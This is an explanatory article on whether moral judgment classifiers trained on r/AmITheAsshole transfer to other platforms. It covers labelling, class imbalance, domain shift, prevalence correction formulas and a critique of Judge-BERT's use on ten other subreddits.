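# Do moral judgment classifiers trained on one online community work on other platforms?

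## What does a moral judgment classifier trained on Reddit predict?

A text classifier is a program that learns to sort writing into categories from examples that people have already sorted. A moral judgment classifier takes a text and outputs whether someone was in the wrong. Many of these classifiers were trained on r/AmITheAsshole (AITA), a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict from their own lives and strangers tell them whether they were at fault. Researchers would like to run them on other platforms, where people constantly judge one another without attaching verdicts. Whether the output means anything there depends first on what the classifier learned from AITA, which differs a good deal from one moral judgment classifier to another.

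### From a story to a label

A thread on AITA starts with a post whose title must begin with "AITA" or "WIBTA" (would I be the asshole, for things the poster has not done yet) and whose body tells the story. Other users reply, and most include a tag in their comment. YTA ("you're the asshole") blames the poster, NTA ("not the asshole") clears the poster, ESH ("everyone sucks here") blames everybody, NAH ("no assholes here") blames nobody, and INFO asks for more information. Readers vote the comments up or down. After 18 hours, a bot takes the tag from the top-scoring comment and pins it to the post as the community's verdict (Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues, 2022, *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas*).

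A typical case comes from *SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021), a dataset built from the forum. The poster opened the door to an insurance salesperson, said "Sorry, not interested" and shut it before the visitor could speak. A friend thought this was rude, but all seven commenters with a recorded verdict sided with the poster.

Part of the forum's appeal is that its users label text unasked, work that researchers normally have to pay people to do. Stagkos Efstathiadis, Paulino-Passos and Toni (2022), in *Explainable Patterns for Distinction and Prediction of Moral Judgement on Reddit*, put the total at more than 800,000 labelled posts and 30 million labelled comments. The forum still draws 2.8 million visitors a week, according to Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*.

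Researchers turn threads into training data in different ways. They extract the tags from comments by pattern matching, and *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) uses a small language model for comments where the pattern fails. Some researchers label each post with the official verdict, which rests on one comment. Haworth, Grover and colleagues, in *Classifying Reasonability in Retellings of Personal Events Shared on Social Media*, instead took the majority among the tagged comments. *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender* (2024) adds up the votes on the comments with each tag and picks the tag with the largest total. The same thread can get different labels under these methods, and voting and forum rules also shape the verdicts.

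Most researchers then combine the four verdicts into two, counting YTA and ESH as "at fault" and NTA and NAH as "not at fault". This can make labeling more consistent. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had two people sort 100 free-text judgments written by language models. The two agreed on 66.1% of them with five categories and on 88.7% when the only question was whether the narrator was to blame. However, combining the verdicts gives a poster who snapped back at someone who behaved worse the same label as a poster who started the conflict.

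### Three tasks that look like one

A *comment classifier* reads a reply and predicts which verdict its writer has expressed. For example, it should label "you had every right to close the door" as "not at fault".

A *post classifier* predicts what the community will decide from the story alone, such as the account of the salesperson at the door, without seeing anyone's reaction to it.

*'Am I the Bad One'?* (Alhassan, Zhang and Schlegel, 2022) separates moral judgment from the detection of *moral foundations*. Moral foundations are a scheme from psychology that sorts moral concerns into types such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, and a moral foundations classifier marks which of these a text touches on. If one commenter calls a poster unfair and another defends the same poster as fair, both comments are about fairness, but they give opposite verdicts. A program could therefore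 detect every appeal to fairness on Twitter without identifying who was to blame. The accuracy figures that researchers have measured across platforms are for moral foundations, so they can't replace the missing figures for verdicts.

### Reading an opinion is easier than guessing one

Stagkos Efstathiadis and colleagues used the same model for the first two tasks: BERT, a neural network that had already learned general patterns of English by predicting missing words in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning BERT means training it further on labelled examples, here comments or stories with their verdicts, which adjusts the network's weights to make its output match the labels.

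The model used about 600,000 comments, with the tags removed so they would not reveal the answer, and correctly classified 86% of the comments it had not seen. This accuracy is close to the 89% of Judge-BERT, an earlier comment classifier that Botzer, Gu and Weninger also applied to other subreddits. On posts, with 97,000 examples, accuracy was 62%.

The gap arises because people write AITA comments to deliver a verdict, and the wording still expresses it after the tag is removed. In a sample of 5,000 comments, 62% of those in which "because" came shortly before "you" blamed the poster, compared with about a third of all comments. A story contains only the events being judged, and its label comes from readers who each apply their own standards. BERT also cuts off text after 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so it misses the end of many posts.

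The text of a post sometimes contains a trace of the verdict. In a sample of 5,000, posters were judged at fault in 35% of posts containing the word "edit", compared with roughly 25% of posts in the whole dataset. Posters add edits after the replies come in, quite possibly to defend themselves, so a classifier that used the word would be relying on a result of the judgment. BERT did not pick up the cue in this dataset. Lourie and colleagues prevented the problem entirely by recovering each original story from a copy that a bot leaves in the comments.

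### Why accuracy needs the class balance beside it

About 75% of the posts in that dataset had a not-at-fault verdict, so a program that always answered "not at fault" would have scored higher than the 62% reported on posts.

Three other measures show this. Suppose the poster is at fault in 25 of 100 stories, and a classifier flags the poster as at fault in 40 stories, 15 of them correctly.

- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 15 of 40, or 0.38.
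- Recall is the share of at-fault stories that the classifier found: 15 of 25, or 0.60.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here 0.46. It stays low if either of them is low.

This classifier also cleared 50 of the 75 blameless posters, so its accuracy is 65%. Always answering "not at fault" gives a higher accuracy, 75%, but a recall and an F1 of zero on the at-fault class. Researchers often average F1 over the classes so that the rare class counts as much as the common one. This average, called *macro-F1*, is 0.60 for the classifier and 0.43 for the constant answer.

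The invented numbers are close to the real ones. BERT had a precision of 0.38, a recall of 0.62 and an F1 of 0.47 on at-fault posts, and an F1 of 0.80 on at-fault comments. When Stagkos Efstathiadis and colleagues balanced the two classes in the test posts, accuracy was again 62%, this time against 50% for random guessing, so the post classifier had learned a little.

Two other groups got higher scores on posts. Alhassan and colleagues gathered about 110,000 posts from 2020 and 2021 and fine-tuned BERT and several related models, first on the natural mix of verdicts and then on subsets with equal numbers of each verdict. Haworth and colleagues used simpler statistical models on posts from the first half of 2020. They dropped every post where the YTA share of the votes was between 30% and 70%, which left 6,874 at-fault posts and 46,906 others. They then discarded most of the larger group to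 get an evenly split set of 13,748 posts.

| Post classifier | Posters at fault | Accuracy | Always guessing the larger class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stagkos Efstathiadis and colleagues, natural mix | about 25% | 62% | about 75% |
| The same, rebalanced test | 50% | 62% | 50% |
| Alhassan and colleagues, natural mix | 22% | 78% | 78% |
| The same, balanced subsets | 50% | 77–88% | 50% |
| Haworth and colleagues, wording only | 50% | 61% | 50% |
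| The same, votes and account data only | 50% | 78% | 50% |

Alhassan and colleagues' 78% accuracy on the natural mix of posts equals the share of not-at-fault posts. Two of their four models never predicted "at fault". BERT occasionally did, and correctly identified 203 of the 6,026 at-fault posts in the test set.

The scores on Alhassan and colleagues' balanced subsets look far better, but the published post counts are inconsistent. One subset covers posts of 316 to 512 words and another covers posts of more than 512 words, and each lists 24,000 at-fault posts, although the whole collection has only 24,105. The likeliest explanation is that the length limits applied only to the not-at-fault posts. If so, a model could predict most of the labels from length alone. In the long subset, every not-at-fault post would exceed 512 words, while about three quarters of the at-fault posts, like posts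 in general, would be shorter. A program that called only the shorter posts "at fault" would be right about 87% of the time. RoBERTa, the model they tested, also scored 87% on this subset. It found 75% of the at-fault posts and cleared 99% of the others, which is close to what that rule would do. Alhassan and colleagues found the much higher score on long posts counterintuitive and attributed it to more regular patterns in longer writing. The length explanation is an inference from their published counts, but it fits well enough that the 87% and 88% scores should not serve as evidence about moral judgment.

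Haworth and colleagues got their best result, an F1 of 0.76, from the number of comments, the ratio of upvotes, the author's standing on Reddit and similar data, without using the wording of the story. Much of this data appears only as the community reacts, so researchers can't use it to predict a verdict in advance, and a platform without AITA's voting has nothing equivalent. With language features alone, F1 fell to 0.61, even with the ambiguous posts removed.

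The even split also inflates the score of 0.76, which came with a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.71. If at-fault posts made up 13% of the data, as they did for Haworth and colleagues before balancing, and the classifier made errors at the same rates, its precision would drop to about 0.42, meaning more than half of the posts it labeled at-fault would be mislabeled.

The two remaining text-only results on balanced data, 61% and 62%, agree closely despite coming from different models and samples. They are the fairest summary of how well that generation of post classifiers could predict moral judgments from the text of a story.

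### One label for a divided crowd

Giving each post a single label treats the verdict as a fact about the story, but readers disagree about many stories. Better models cannot remove this limit. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) grouped AITA posts from late 2024 by how far the commenters agreed, from an even split to full consensus, and found the groups nearly equal in size, so close calls were about as common as clear ones.

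*SCRUPLES*, a dataset by Lourie and colleagues, pairs 32,766 stories with 626,714 individual judgments, a median of eight per story. The task is to predict how the judgments on each story divide. In one part of the data, 54.4% of individual judgments blamed the other party, 29.8% the poster, 8.9% nobody and 4.8% everybody, while 2.1% asked for more information.

Even a predictor with perfect knowledge of the community's views would make mistakes on this task. If 60% of the community would blame a poster, a predictor given that exact figure will still be wrong whenever the few people who commented happened to lean the other way. Lourie and colleagues estimated how well such a predictor would score. They treated the votes on each story as random draws from hidden proportions, worked out which proportions were plausible given those votes and the pattern across all stories, and averaged the predictor's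 score over them. With five classes, its macro-F1 was 0.71, compared with 0.49 for human judges and about 0.30 for the best fine-tuned models. These scores can be compared with each other but not with the two-class scores above, because five classes are much harder. The ceiling of 0.71 means that a good part of the "error" in this task is disagreement among people.

The rest of the gap seems to come from the difficulty of following the stories. Lourie and colleagues also asked which of two short actions, described without any story, was less ethical. The best model had a macro-F1 of 0.78, against 0.80 for people. They concluded that the models had more trouble with following long, complicated stories than with basic moral knowledge.

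They also changed the model to output a range of possible splits in the crowd's verdicts instead of a single probability. When an ordinary classifier gives a 50% chance of blame, it may mean that the crowd will split evenly, or that the crowd will agree but the model can't predict on which verdict. A range distinguishes these two cases. This change slightly improved the predicted proportions.

Other studies predict each commenter's verdict rather than a single community verdict. *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization* (Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues, 2022) did this with 210,000 judgments by 13,000 commenters. In *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025), models predicted a person's next verdict better from five of their earlier comments, chosen for similarity, than from everything they had posted.

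A post classifier therefore predicts how the people who happened to be on AITA reacted, which is narrower than the word "moral" suggests. Lourie and colleagues warned that "one community's norms may be inappropriate when applied to another".

### Newer models on the same forum

The scores so far were measured on fine-tuned models from 2021 and 2022. Researchers now mostly prompt a large language model for a verdict instead of fine-tuning a classifier.

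*SocialGaze* (2024) is a method that makes a language model deliberate before it judges. It raised the F1 of GPT-3.5 by 11 points. Even with the method, the models gave YTA verdicts too often, in 24% of cases compared with 16% for the human consensus.

Russo and colleagues tested ten models in 2025 on 1,618 AITA dilemmas, which they had rewritten to make the source hard to recognise. For each dilemma, they collected as many judgments from each model as there were from people, then compared the shares that called the behaviour acceptable. The average gap was 25 percentage points for the best single models and 22 for a panel of several models. The models agreed with people on dilemmas where nearly everyone gave the same judgment. The gap for the GPT models rose to 34 points on dilemmas that split people almost evenly, often because a model gave the same answer, usually "acceptable", nearly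 every time.

By 2026, it was clear that the models leaned toward acquittal. In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) ran four models on 11,270 conflicts where at least 70% of AITA's judges had agreed, in versions that varied the genders of the people involved. Depending on the model, the poster was classified as at fault in 4% to 25% of cases. This sixfold difference means that the choice of model alone could decide how much wrongdoing a researcher finds, even on Reddit posts where the judges largely agreed.

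## What can change when the classifier is moved to another platform?

A classifier's published accuracy applies to text like that in its test set. When a researcher moves a classifier from AITA (the source community) to another site (the target platform), the texts, the mix of verdicts and the standards of the people judging may all differ. Any difference that can change the classifier's performance is a *domain shift*. Researchers sort these shifts into kinds because they can correct for some using only unlabelled text from the target platform, but need new labels for others.

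### One quarrel, three kinds of shift

Let x be a text and y its label, either "at fault" or "not at fault". P(x) describes how common each sort of text is, and P(y) describes how common each label is. P(y|x) is the probability of a label for a given text, such as the chance that a community blames the poster after reading a particular story.

Imagine a woman who skips her brother's wedding because he did not invite her partner, and who then writes about it online.

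In *covariate shift*, the distribution of texts, P(x), changes, but the probability of each judgment given the text, P(y|x), stays the same. Someone describing a quarrel on AITA would probably give a long account, since the posts collected for *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (Botzer, Gu and Weninger, 2021) average 381 words. On a site built for short messages, the same person might write only two sentences, and quarrels about weddings might be rarer there than quarrels about rent. Readers on the two sites would still judge any particular text the same way.

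In *prevalence shift*, P(y) changes while the kinds of text within each label stay the same. For example, the other site might be for confessions, so that 60% of the people describing family quarrels there were at fault, compared with 25% on AITA. Those at fault would still tell their stories as they would on AITA. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) lists "label shift", "target shift", "prior probability shift" and several other names for this.

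The share of judgments that blame the poster varies even within AITA. About 36% of the comments in Botzer and colleagues' data do so, well above the roughly 25% for posts. *amitheasshole flairs*, a web page with figures from one of the forum's bots, lists 16% of posts from November 2022 to April 2023 as YTA and 4% as ESH, so the poster was judged at fault in 20%.

In *concept shift*, P(y|x) itself changes. The woman posts the same story, word for word, on AITA and on a forum whose members put family duty first. AITA users clear her, but the forum's members blame her.

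Comments can undergo concept shift too, for example if a researcher wants to know whether commenters blame the person under discussion. On AITA that person is the poster, and "Your brother sounds awful" clears them. Under a news story about somebody's brother, "he sounds awful" blames the person under discussion, so almost the same words need the opposite label.

Prevalence shift also changes P(y|x) for ambiguous texts. Suppose that 1% of the comments blaming the poster and 1% of those clearing the poster just say "Wow". A "Wow" then has a 36% chance of expressing blame on AITA, and a 5% chance on a platform where 5% of comments blame the poster. This difference comes entirely from the share of blaming comments, since commenters' standards are the same. Concept shift is a change in P(y|x) that differences in label shares can't explain.

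### What unlabelled text can fix

Unlabelled text from the target platform shows what people write there but not how they would judge it. Users of two sites could reach opposite verdicts on identical stories, and a researcher with only the stories could not tell. For this reason, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, say that a classifier cannot be adapted without target labels unless one makes some assumption about what the two datasets have in common. Concept shift breaks the assumptions behind the standard corrections, so a researcher who suspects it needs labels from the target platform.

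Covariate shift is easier to correct. The researcher retrains the classifier, weighting each AITA example by its frequency on the target platform divided by its frequency on AITA. If two-sentence accounts are five times as common on the target, each one counts five times. This works only if verdicts on a given text are the same on both platforms and AITA has at least some examples of every kind of story on the target, since weighting can't make up for missing kinds. The weights are also hard to estimate because text is so varied. A common shortcut is to train a second model to distinguish AITA text from target text, but Lipton and colleagues note that the resulting weights aren't guaranteed to be correct.

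For prevalence shift, they prove that a correction works under three conditions:

- Texts with the same label look alike in both places.
- Every label that occurs on the target also occurs in the training data.
- The classifier's outputs distinguish the labels. With two labels, this means only that it flags truly blaming comments at a different rate from the rest.

The classifier can otherwise be inaccurate, because the correction uses its known error rates.

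Which assumption is more plausible depends on whether the label or the text comes first. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) illustrates this with product reviews. A reviewer decides whether to recommend the product before writing the review, so the label produces the text, and prevalence shift is the natural model. Other shoppers decide whether the review is helpful based on what it says, so the text produces the label, which fits covariate shift. By the same reasoning, prevalence shift suits a comment classifier, since commenters have a verdict in mind when they write. Covariate shift suits a post classifier, since the story comes before the verdict.

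Lipton and colleagues point out that neither assumption holds if something unobserved influences both the text and the label. The age of a site's members, for example, could easily affect both the quarrels they get into and how they judge those quarrels.

### The same classifier with fewer blaming comments

Prevalence shift alone can make a classifier perform much worse. Judge-BERT, the comment classifier that Botzer and colleagues trained on AITA, is a good example because they published enough figures to calculate its error rates.

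Their data contain 1,260,818 comments, of which 451,909 (35.8%) blame the poster. The classifier identified blaming comments with a precision of 0.856 and a recall of 0.835. In a typical 10,000 comments, 3,584 blame the poster, and the classifier finds 2,992 of them. Since 85.6% of the comments it flags are blaming, it flags about 3,497 in total, 505 of them wrongly. The other 6,416 comments clear the poster, so the *false positive rate*, the share of non-blaming comments that the classifier flags as blaming, is 505 out of 6,416, or 0.079. These counts imply an accuracy of 89.0%, which matches the published figure.

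If the classifier is moved to a platform where only 5% of comments blame the poster, 500 of 10,000 comments will be blaming. If its recall and false positive rate stay the same, the classifier will find 417 of those and wrongly flag 747 of the other 9,500.

| | AITA | Target platform |
|---|---|---|
| Truly blaming | 35.8% | 5.0% |
| Flagged as blaming | 35.0% | 11.6% |
| Precision | 0.86 | 0.36 |
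| Accuracy | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Nearly two thirds of the flags are now wrong, and the classifier reports more than twice as much blame as there is. Its accuracy has nevertheless gone up, because most comments are now of the kind it handles best. A researcher who checked only accuracy would conclude that the transfer had gone well. (Always answering "not blaming" would score 95%.)

On AITA, the reported share happened to be nearly right because the missed comments and the false alarms almost cancelled out. That balance depends on how common blame is. On a site where nobody blamed anybody, this classifier would still report 7.9% blame. Counting a classifier's labels and reporting the total is called "classify and count", and González and colleagues treat it as the naive baseline that any serious method should beat.

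The correction takes one line of algebra. Let p be the true share of blaming comments, r the reported share, R the recall and F the false positive rate. The classifier flags a fraction R of the blaming comments and a fraction F of the others:

r = p × R + (1 − p) × F

Solving for p gives

p = (r − F) ÷ (R − F)

With the numbers above, this is (0.1164 − 0.0787) ÷ (0.8348 − 0.0787) = 0.0377 ÷ 0.7561, or 5.0%, which is the true share. The researcher needs the error rates from AITA and the reported share from the target platform, but no labels from the target.

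Rogan and Gladen derived this formula for disease screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. Lipton and colleagues extended the approach to modern classifiers with any number of labels. They replace R and F with a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often each true label gets each predicted label, and invert it. A second family of methods uses the classifier's probabilities to find the mix of labels that makes the target data most likely. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) compares the two approaches, which both rely on the texts within each label staying the same across platforms.

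The corrected figure estimates only the overall share. It can't be used to identify which 417 of the 1,164 flagged comments were flagged correctly, so the classifier's precision is still 0.36 in a study that follows individual users or threads.

### When the error rates change as well

The formula recovered 5% because the example kept recall and the false positive rate fixed, but there are good reasons to expect both to change on another platform. In Botzer and colleagues' data, "you" is among the words most typical of blaming comments, because commenters are addressing the person they judge. Where commenters mostly blame a politician or a stranger in a video, "you" would be a much weaker clue, and recall would probably fall.

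The following table applies the AITA correction when the error rates on the target have changed. The true share is 5% in every row.

| Error rates on the target | Reported share | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| Same as on AITA | 11.6% | 5.0% |
| Recall falls from 0.835 to 0.60 | 10.5% | 3.4% |
| False positive rate rises from 0.079 to 0.12 | 15.6% | 10.2% |
| False positive rate falls from 0.079 to 0.03 | 7.0% | −1.1% |

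A large drop in recall makes the estimate about a third too low. A rise of four percentage points in the false positive rate doubles it, because that rate applies to 95% of the comments. The negative share in the last row is at least a warning. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator for epidemiologists, includes a note that results below zero or above one are inconsistent with the assumed error rates. The estimates of 3.4% and 10.2% are also wrong but give no such warning, because they look plausible.

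Weak classifiers make this worse because the formula divides by R − F. For Judge-BERT, R − F is 0.76, so an error of one percentage point in the reported share becomes 1.3 points in the corrected one. Stagkos Efstathiadis and colleagues' post classifier has a recall of 0.62 and a false positive rate of 0.38, so R − F is 0.24 and the same error becomes about four points. If a classifier flags both kinds of text at the same rate, R − F is zero and the formula is undefined.

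Wu and Resnick found the same pattern in simulated data, where the true share of a label was known. They raised that share from 20% to 60% by prevalence shift alone and then estimated it under two assumptions. When they correctly assumed prevalence shift, a strong classifier and a weak one both came within a percentage point of 60%. When they wrongly assumed that a text with a given score always has the same chance of carrying the label, the strong classifier gave 53% and the weak one 24%.

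Wu and Resnick also tried this on real comments, though for toxicity rather than moral verdicts. They paid crowd workers to label about 1,150 comments from each of Reddit, Twitter and YouTube, all from August 2021, and used the labels to correct the scores of Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. Then they estimated the share of toxic comments on each platform for every week of 2022. Toward the end of the year, their estimates for Twitter were lower than those for Reddit if they assumed prevalence shift, and higher if they assumed that scores kept their meaning. The choice of assumption mattered far more than sampling error. This was a fairly easy test, because each platform had its own labels and the researchers extrapolated only over time. Applying AITA's error rates to a platform with no labels is a larger extrapolation. Wu and Resnick advise always gathering some human labels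 when estimating a share with a classifier trained on other data.

More sophisticated methods have not solved the problem. González and colleagues simulated several kinds of shift and tested existing methods for estimating shares under each kind. Many methods that worked well under prevalence shift worked poorly under other kinds, and none was robust to all of them.

A researcher can check whether prevalence shift is plausible. Lipton and colleagues suggest reweighting the source texts to match the estimated mix of labels in the target texts, then comparing the two collections. If only prevalence has changed, they should differ by no more than chance. AITA comments average 57 words and give a reason for the verdict, so even after reweighting they would almost certainly differ from a collection of tweets by more than chance.

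### Comments that judge nobody

The comments discussed so far all blame or clear someone. This is nearly true of all comments on AITA because the rules ask for a verdict in every top-level comment (a direct reply to the post). The exceptions are INFO comments and replies further down the thread, which need no tag.

Researchers usually delete these exceptions before training. Botzer and colleagues removed INFO comments and comments without a tag. Stagkos Efstathiadis and colleagues reached their 600,000 comments partly by dropping untagged comments and lower-level replies. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026) also excludes INFO comments and keeps only top-level comments with a clear verdict. This is sensible in a study of how AITA judges people, but it leaves a classifier with no training examples of comments that judge nobody and no label for them.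 Given "Happy birthday!", the classifier still has to divide its probability between blaming and clearing. When Botzer and colleagues applied their classifier to r/CasualConversation, some of the posts it marked as positive had no moral content.

Excluding comments the classifier is unsure about is not a reliable fix. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, as Wu and Resnick note, and a middling score can just as well come from a comment that expresses a mixed verdict.

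Most comments on other platforms probably pass no judgment on anyone. Atari, Mehl and colleagues (2023), in *The paucity of morality in everyday talk*, had people code 50,961 snippets of recorded conversation and found moral content in 4.7% of them. A classifier found it in 2.2% of 111,886 Facebook posts. People in the same project guessed that about a fifth of their daily conversations touched on morality. These figures are only a rough guide to how often people pass judgment. The coders counted "I love you too sweet pea" as moral content, under care, though it judges nobody. The Facebook data were people's own status updates, and replies to someone's account of a quarrel would surely contain more judgments. The participants were all American and were not a representative sample.

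Suppose that 50 of 1,000 comments on the new platform pass judgment, with 18 blaming and 32 clearing, which is about AITA's ratio. The other 950 judge nobody, and Judge-BERT has no label for them. Its error rates on AITA can be used to estimate how many of the 50 it will misclassify, but not how it will label the 950, because the test data contained no comments like them.

If the classifier flagged 7.9% of the 950 non-judging comments as blaming, the same rate as for clearing comments, it would report 9.2% blame, and the correction would recover the true 1.8%. If it flagged 30% of them, it would report 30%, and the correction would barely change that figure. If it flagged 1%, the corrected share would be −6.8%. The corrected share therefore depends on a rate that nobody can measure on AITA data with the non-judging comments removed. Even in the first case, the classifier would label 91% of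 comments as clearing someone, when only 3.2% do.

This breaks the second of the three conditions for correcting prevalence shift, that every label on the target also occurs in training. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, showed that a researcher can sometimes still estimate the new label's share without any labeled texts from the target. One sufficient condition is that each known label has some texts that appear under it and never under any other label, including the new one.

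For example, suppose that 2% of clearing comments on AITA contain "you had every right", and that no other comments do. If 0.1% of comments on the target contain the phrase, then 0.1 ÷ 2, or 5%, of the comments there must be clearing someone. The researcher makes the same estimate for blaming comments, and the remaining share judges nobody. Garg and colleagues use a more elaborate method, because separate estimates for each label accumulate errors. Their method first estimates the balance among the known labels and resamples the source data to match, then separates the new label from all the others in one step. On seven datasets of images, newsgroup messages and medical or biological data, in which they had created the shift themselves, it improved accuracy on the target by 10–25% over earlier methods.

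None of those datasets resembles a move from AITA to another platform. For that move, the method would still need clearing comments to look the same in both places. They may not, because AITA asks commenters to explain their verdicts, and a one-line reply elsewhere has less room for a telltale phrase such as "you had every right". If clearing comments on the other platform used that phrase half as often, the estimated share of clearing comments would fall from 5% to 2.5%, and the method would count the other half of them as comments that judge nobody.

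## How did a classifier trained on r/AmITheAsshole do on other subreddits?

Botzer, Gu and Weninger trained Judge-BERT on AITA comments and ran it on ten other subreddits, but their 2021 preprint gives its accuracy on AITA and not on the other ten. No other group appears to have published a direct application of this kind. This was a small change of setting, since the new communities share AITA's website, its voting system and presumably many of its users. The researchers concluded that posts get higher scores when commenters side with the poster, that a small group of users attracts much of the blame, and that men receive more blame than women. Each conclusion depends on what kinds of errors the classifier makes on the ten subreddits.

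### How they built Judge-BERT

Botzer and colleagues took posts from January 2017 to August 2019 and kept those with at least 50 comments, so that the labels would reflect a proper discussion. This left 7,500 posts, with an average of 168 tagged top-level comments each. Of these comments, 57% were tagged NTA, 30% YTA, 7% NAH and 6% ESH.

They combined the four verdicts into two and compared four models:

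- Naive Bayes counts how often each word occurs in blaming comments and in the others, then adds up the evidence from the words in a new comment.
- Doc2Vec turns each comment into a list of numbers that reflects its wording, and a simple statistical classifier sorts the lists.
- The third model does the same with numbers from the ready-made BERT network.
- Judge-BERT is BERT after fine-tuning on the AITA comments.

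They split the data into five equal parts, trained each model on four and tested it on the other, and repeated this until each part had been used for testing.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "not blaming" | 64.2% | – | 0 | 0 |
| Doc2Vec | 65.9% | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| BERT without fine-tuning | 70.1% | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Naive Bayes | 72.1% | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
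| Judge-BERT | 89.0% | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Fine-tuning raised BERT's accuracy by 19 points. Some of what BERT learned must be ordinary English for blaming people, which would be useful on other platforms, but the rest could be habits specific to AITA.

### Did the comments give the verdict away?

In the preprint, the researchers don't say whether they removed the verdict tags from the training comments, but their results suggest they did. With the tags left in, Naive Bayes could have classified nearly every comment correctly from "NTA" and "YTA" alone, but it scored 72%. "NTA" would also have dominated the researchers' list of the words most typical of comments that clear the poster, but that list consists mainly of function words (words like "the" and "of").

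However, removing the tags doesn't remove every statement of the verdict. "Suck" is among the five words most typical of blaming comments, probably because people who choose ESH ("everyone sucks here") also write things like "you both suck". *Morality in the mundane* (2023), a study of the reasoning in AITA comments, notes that some commenters write phrases like "not the a-hole" instead of the abbreviation.

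These phrases do express judgment, so it makes sense for a classifier to use them on AITA. But people on a relationship advice forum have no reason to use them. They are more likely to write "sit down with her and apologise", which also implies that the poster was at fault. A classifier that relied on the phrases would miss this, and its 89% would overstate how well it detects blame elsewhere. Deleting the phrases from the AITA test comments and measuring accuracy again would show how much it relies on them, but the preprint doesn't report this test.

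A classifier can also use a story's subject to predict the verdict. The names of several Ivy League universities are among the 50 words most typical of comments clearing the poster. Botzer and colleagues found that many posters had asked whether they were wrong to attend one of these universities when a relative or partner had not got in. A classifier could learn from those threads to associate "Yale" with "not at fault", which would not help it on another forum.

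The test on AITA might not expose this problem. With 168 comments per post, a random split puts comments from nearly every thread in both the training and the test data. Commenters in one thread often agree, so the classifier could recognise a story from its details and repeat the thread's usual verdict. Keeping each thread entirely in either the training or the test data would prevent this, but the preprint doesn't say whether the researchers did so.

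### Choosing ten similar forums

Botzer and colleagues chose ten subreddits that resemble AITA, to limit the errors caused by using the classifier outside the community it was trained on. Five offer advice (r/relationships, r/relationship_advice, r/dating, r/dating_advice and r/legaladvice). Three are for confessions and venting (r/confessions, r/offmychest and r/TrueOffMyChest). The other two are for conversation (r/CasualConversation and r/changemyview, where people post opinions for others to dispute).

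Judge-BERT classified the highest-scoring top-level comment on each post, and the post counted as negatively judged if the classifier labelled that comment as blaming. This imitates AITA, where the top comment decides the official verdict. But AITA readers are voting on verdicts, while r/legaladvice readers may upvote a comment because it explains tenancy law well.

The stories on some of these forums probably resemble AITA's. Russo and colleagues rewrote AITA posts to disguise their source, then asked a language model three times whether each one came from AITA. Only 7.2% of the posts went unrecognised all three times. This may be because AITA stories are very distinctive, or because the model labels any personal dilemma as AITA, in which case it would also mislabel many posts on r/relationships. But Judge-BERT takes replies as input, and those probably differ more than the stories do, because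 only AITA has rules that call for a verdict and a reason.

Botzer and colleagues acknowledged in the preprint that they were "unable to verify if the classifier generalizes well to the other subreddits". Stagkos Efstathiadis and colleagues called these applications "out-of-distribution", meaning the text differs from the classifier's training data.

The journal version, *Analysis of Moral Judgment on Reddit* (2022), added a check by human annotators, according to a summary on the University of Notre Dame's technology ethics site. Neither that summary nor the abstract of Botzer's 2023 dissertation, *Navigating Social Media Narratives*, which also covers moral judgments, specifies what the annotators labelled, which subreddits it came from or how often they agreed. They may have labelled AITA comments, which would check a figure already available from the tags. But if they labelled comments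 from the other ten subreddits, this would be the first labelled test of an AITA verdict classifier outside AITA, though still within Reddit.

### Popular posts and sympathetic replies

Botzer and colleagues first compared the classifier's labels with post scores (upvotes minus downvotes), using posts from 2018. Posts with a positive label scored significantly higher. When the researchers read some of these posts, they often found that somebody had wronged the poster, and that replies expressed sympathy for the poster and anger at the other person. Replies with a negative label typically pointed out what the poster had done wrong, or just insulted them. These examples suggest that the classifier does detect real blame on the new subreddits, but they don't show how often.

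r/CasualConversation had a much higher share of positive labels than most of the other subreddits, but these labels are less meaningful because most of its posts are about innocuous topics and Judge-BERT has no label for replies that judge nobody.

This makes rankings of subreddits unreliable. Suppose 90% of comments on one forum pass judgment and only 20% do on another, but on both forums 30% of those judgments blame the poster. If Judge-BERT keeps its AITA error rates and labels 8% of non-judging comments as blaming, it will label 28% of all comments on the first forum as blaming and 12% on the second. The second forum would look much kinder, even though its members are just as harsh when they judge.

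The same problem could affect the result about scores. If popular posts attract more jokes and congratulations, and the classifier labels these as positive, then popularity would correlate with positive labels even if readers' moral views had no effect on their votes. Botzer and colleagues could check this by repeating the analysis on comments that a person had confirmed as judgments.

They also argued that favourable judgments cause higher scores, reasoning that the post comes before the votes and its text rarely changes, so the influence can run only from the post to the score. But the label comes from the top comment, not the post. Someone wrote that comment later, and readers voted it to the top, often while also voting on the post. A reader who likes the poster may well upvote both the post and a kind reply. A funny or well-written post could also earn both a high score and a friendly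 answer. The data support a correlation between scores and the classifier's labels, but not the causal claim.

### Users who attract blame

Botzer and colleagues then ran the classifier on the highest-scoring reply to every post and comment, and counted each result as a judgment of the user who received the reply. Among users with at least 50 such judgments, about 10% received almost 40% of the negative ones.

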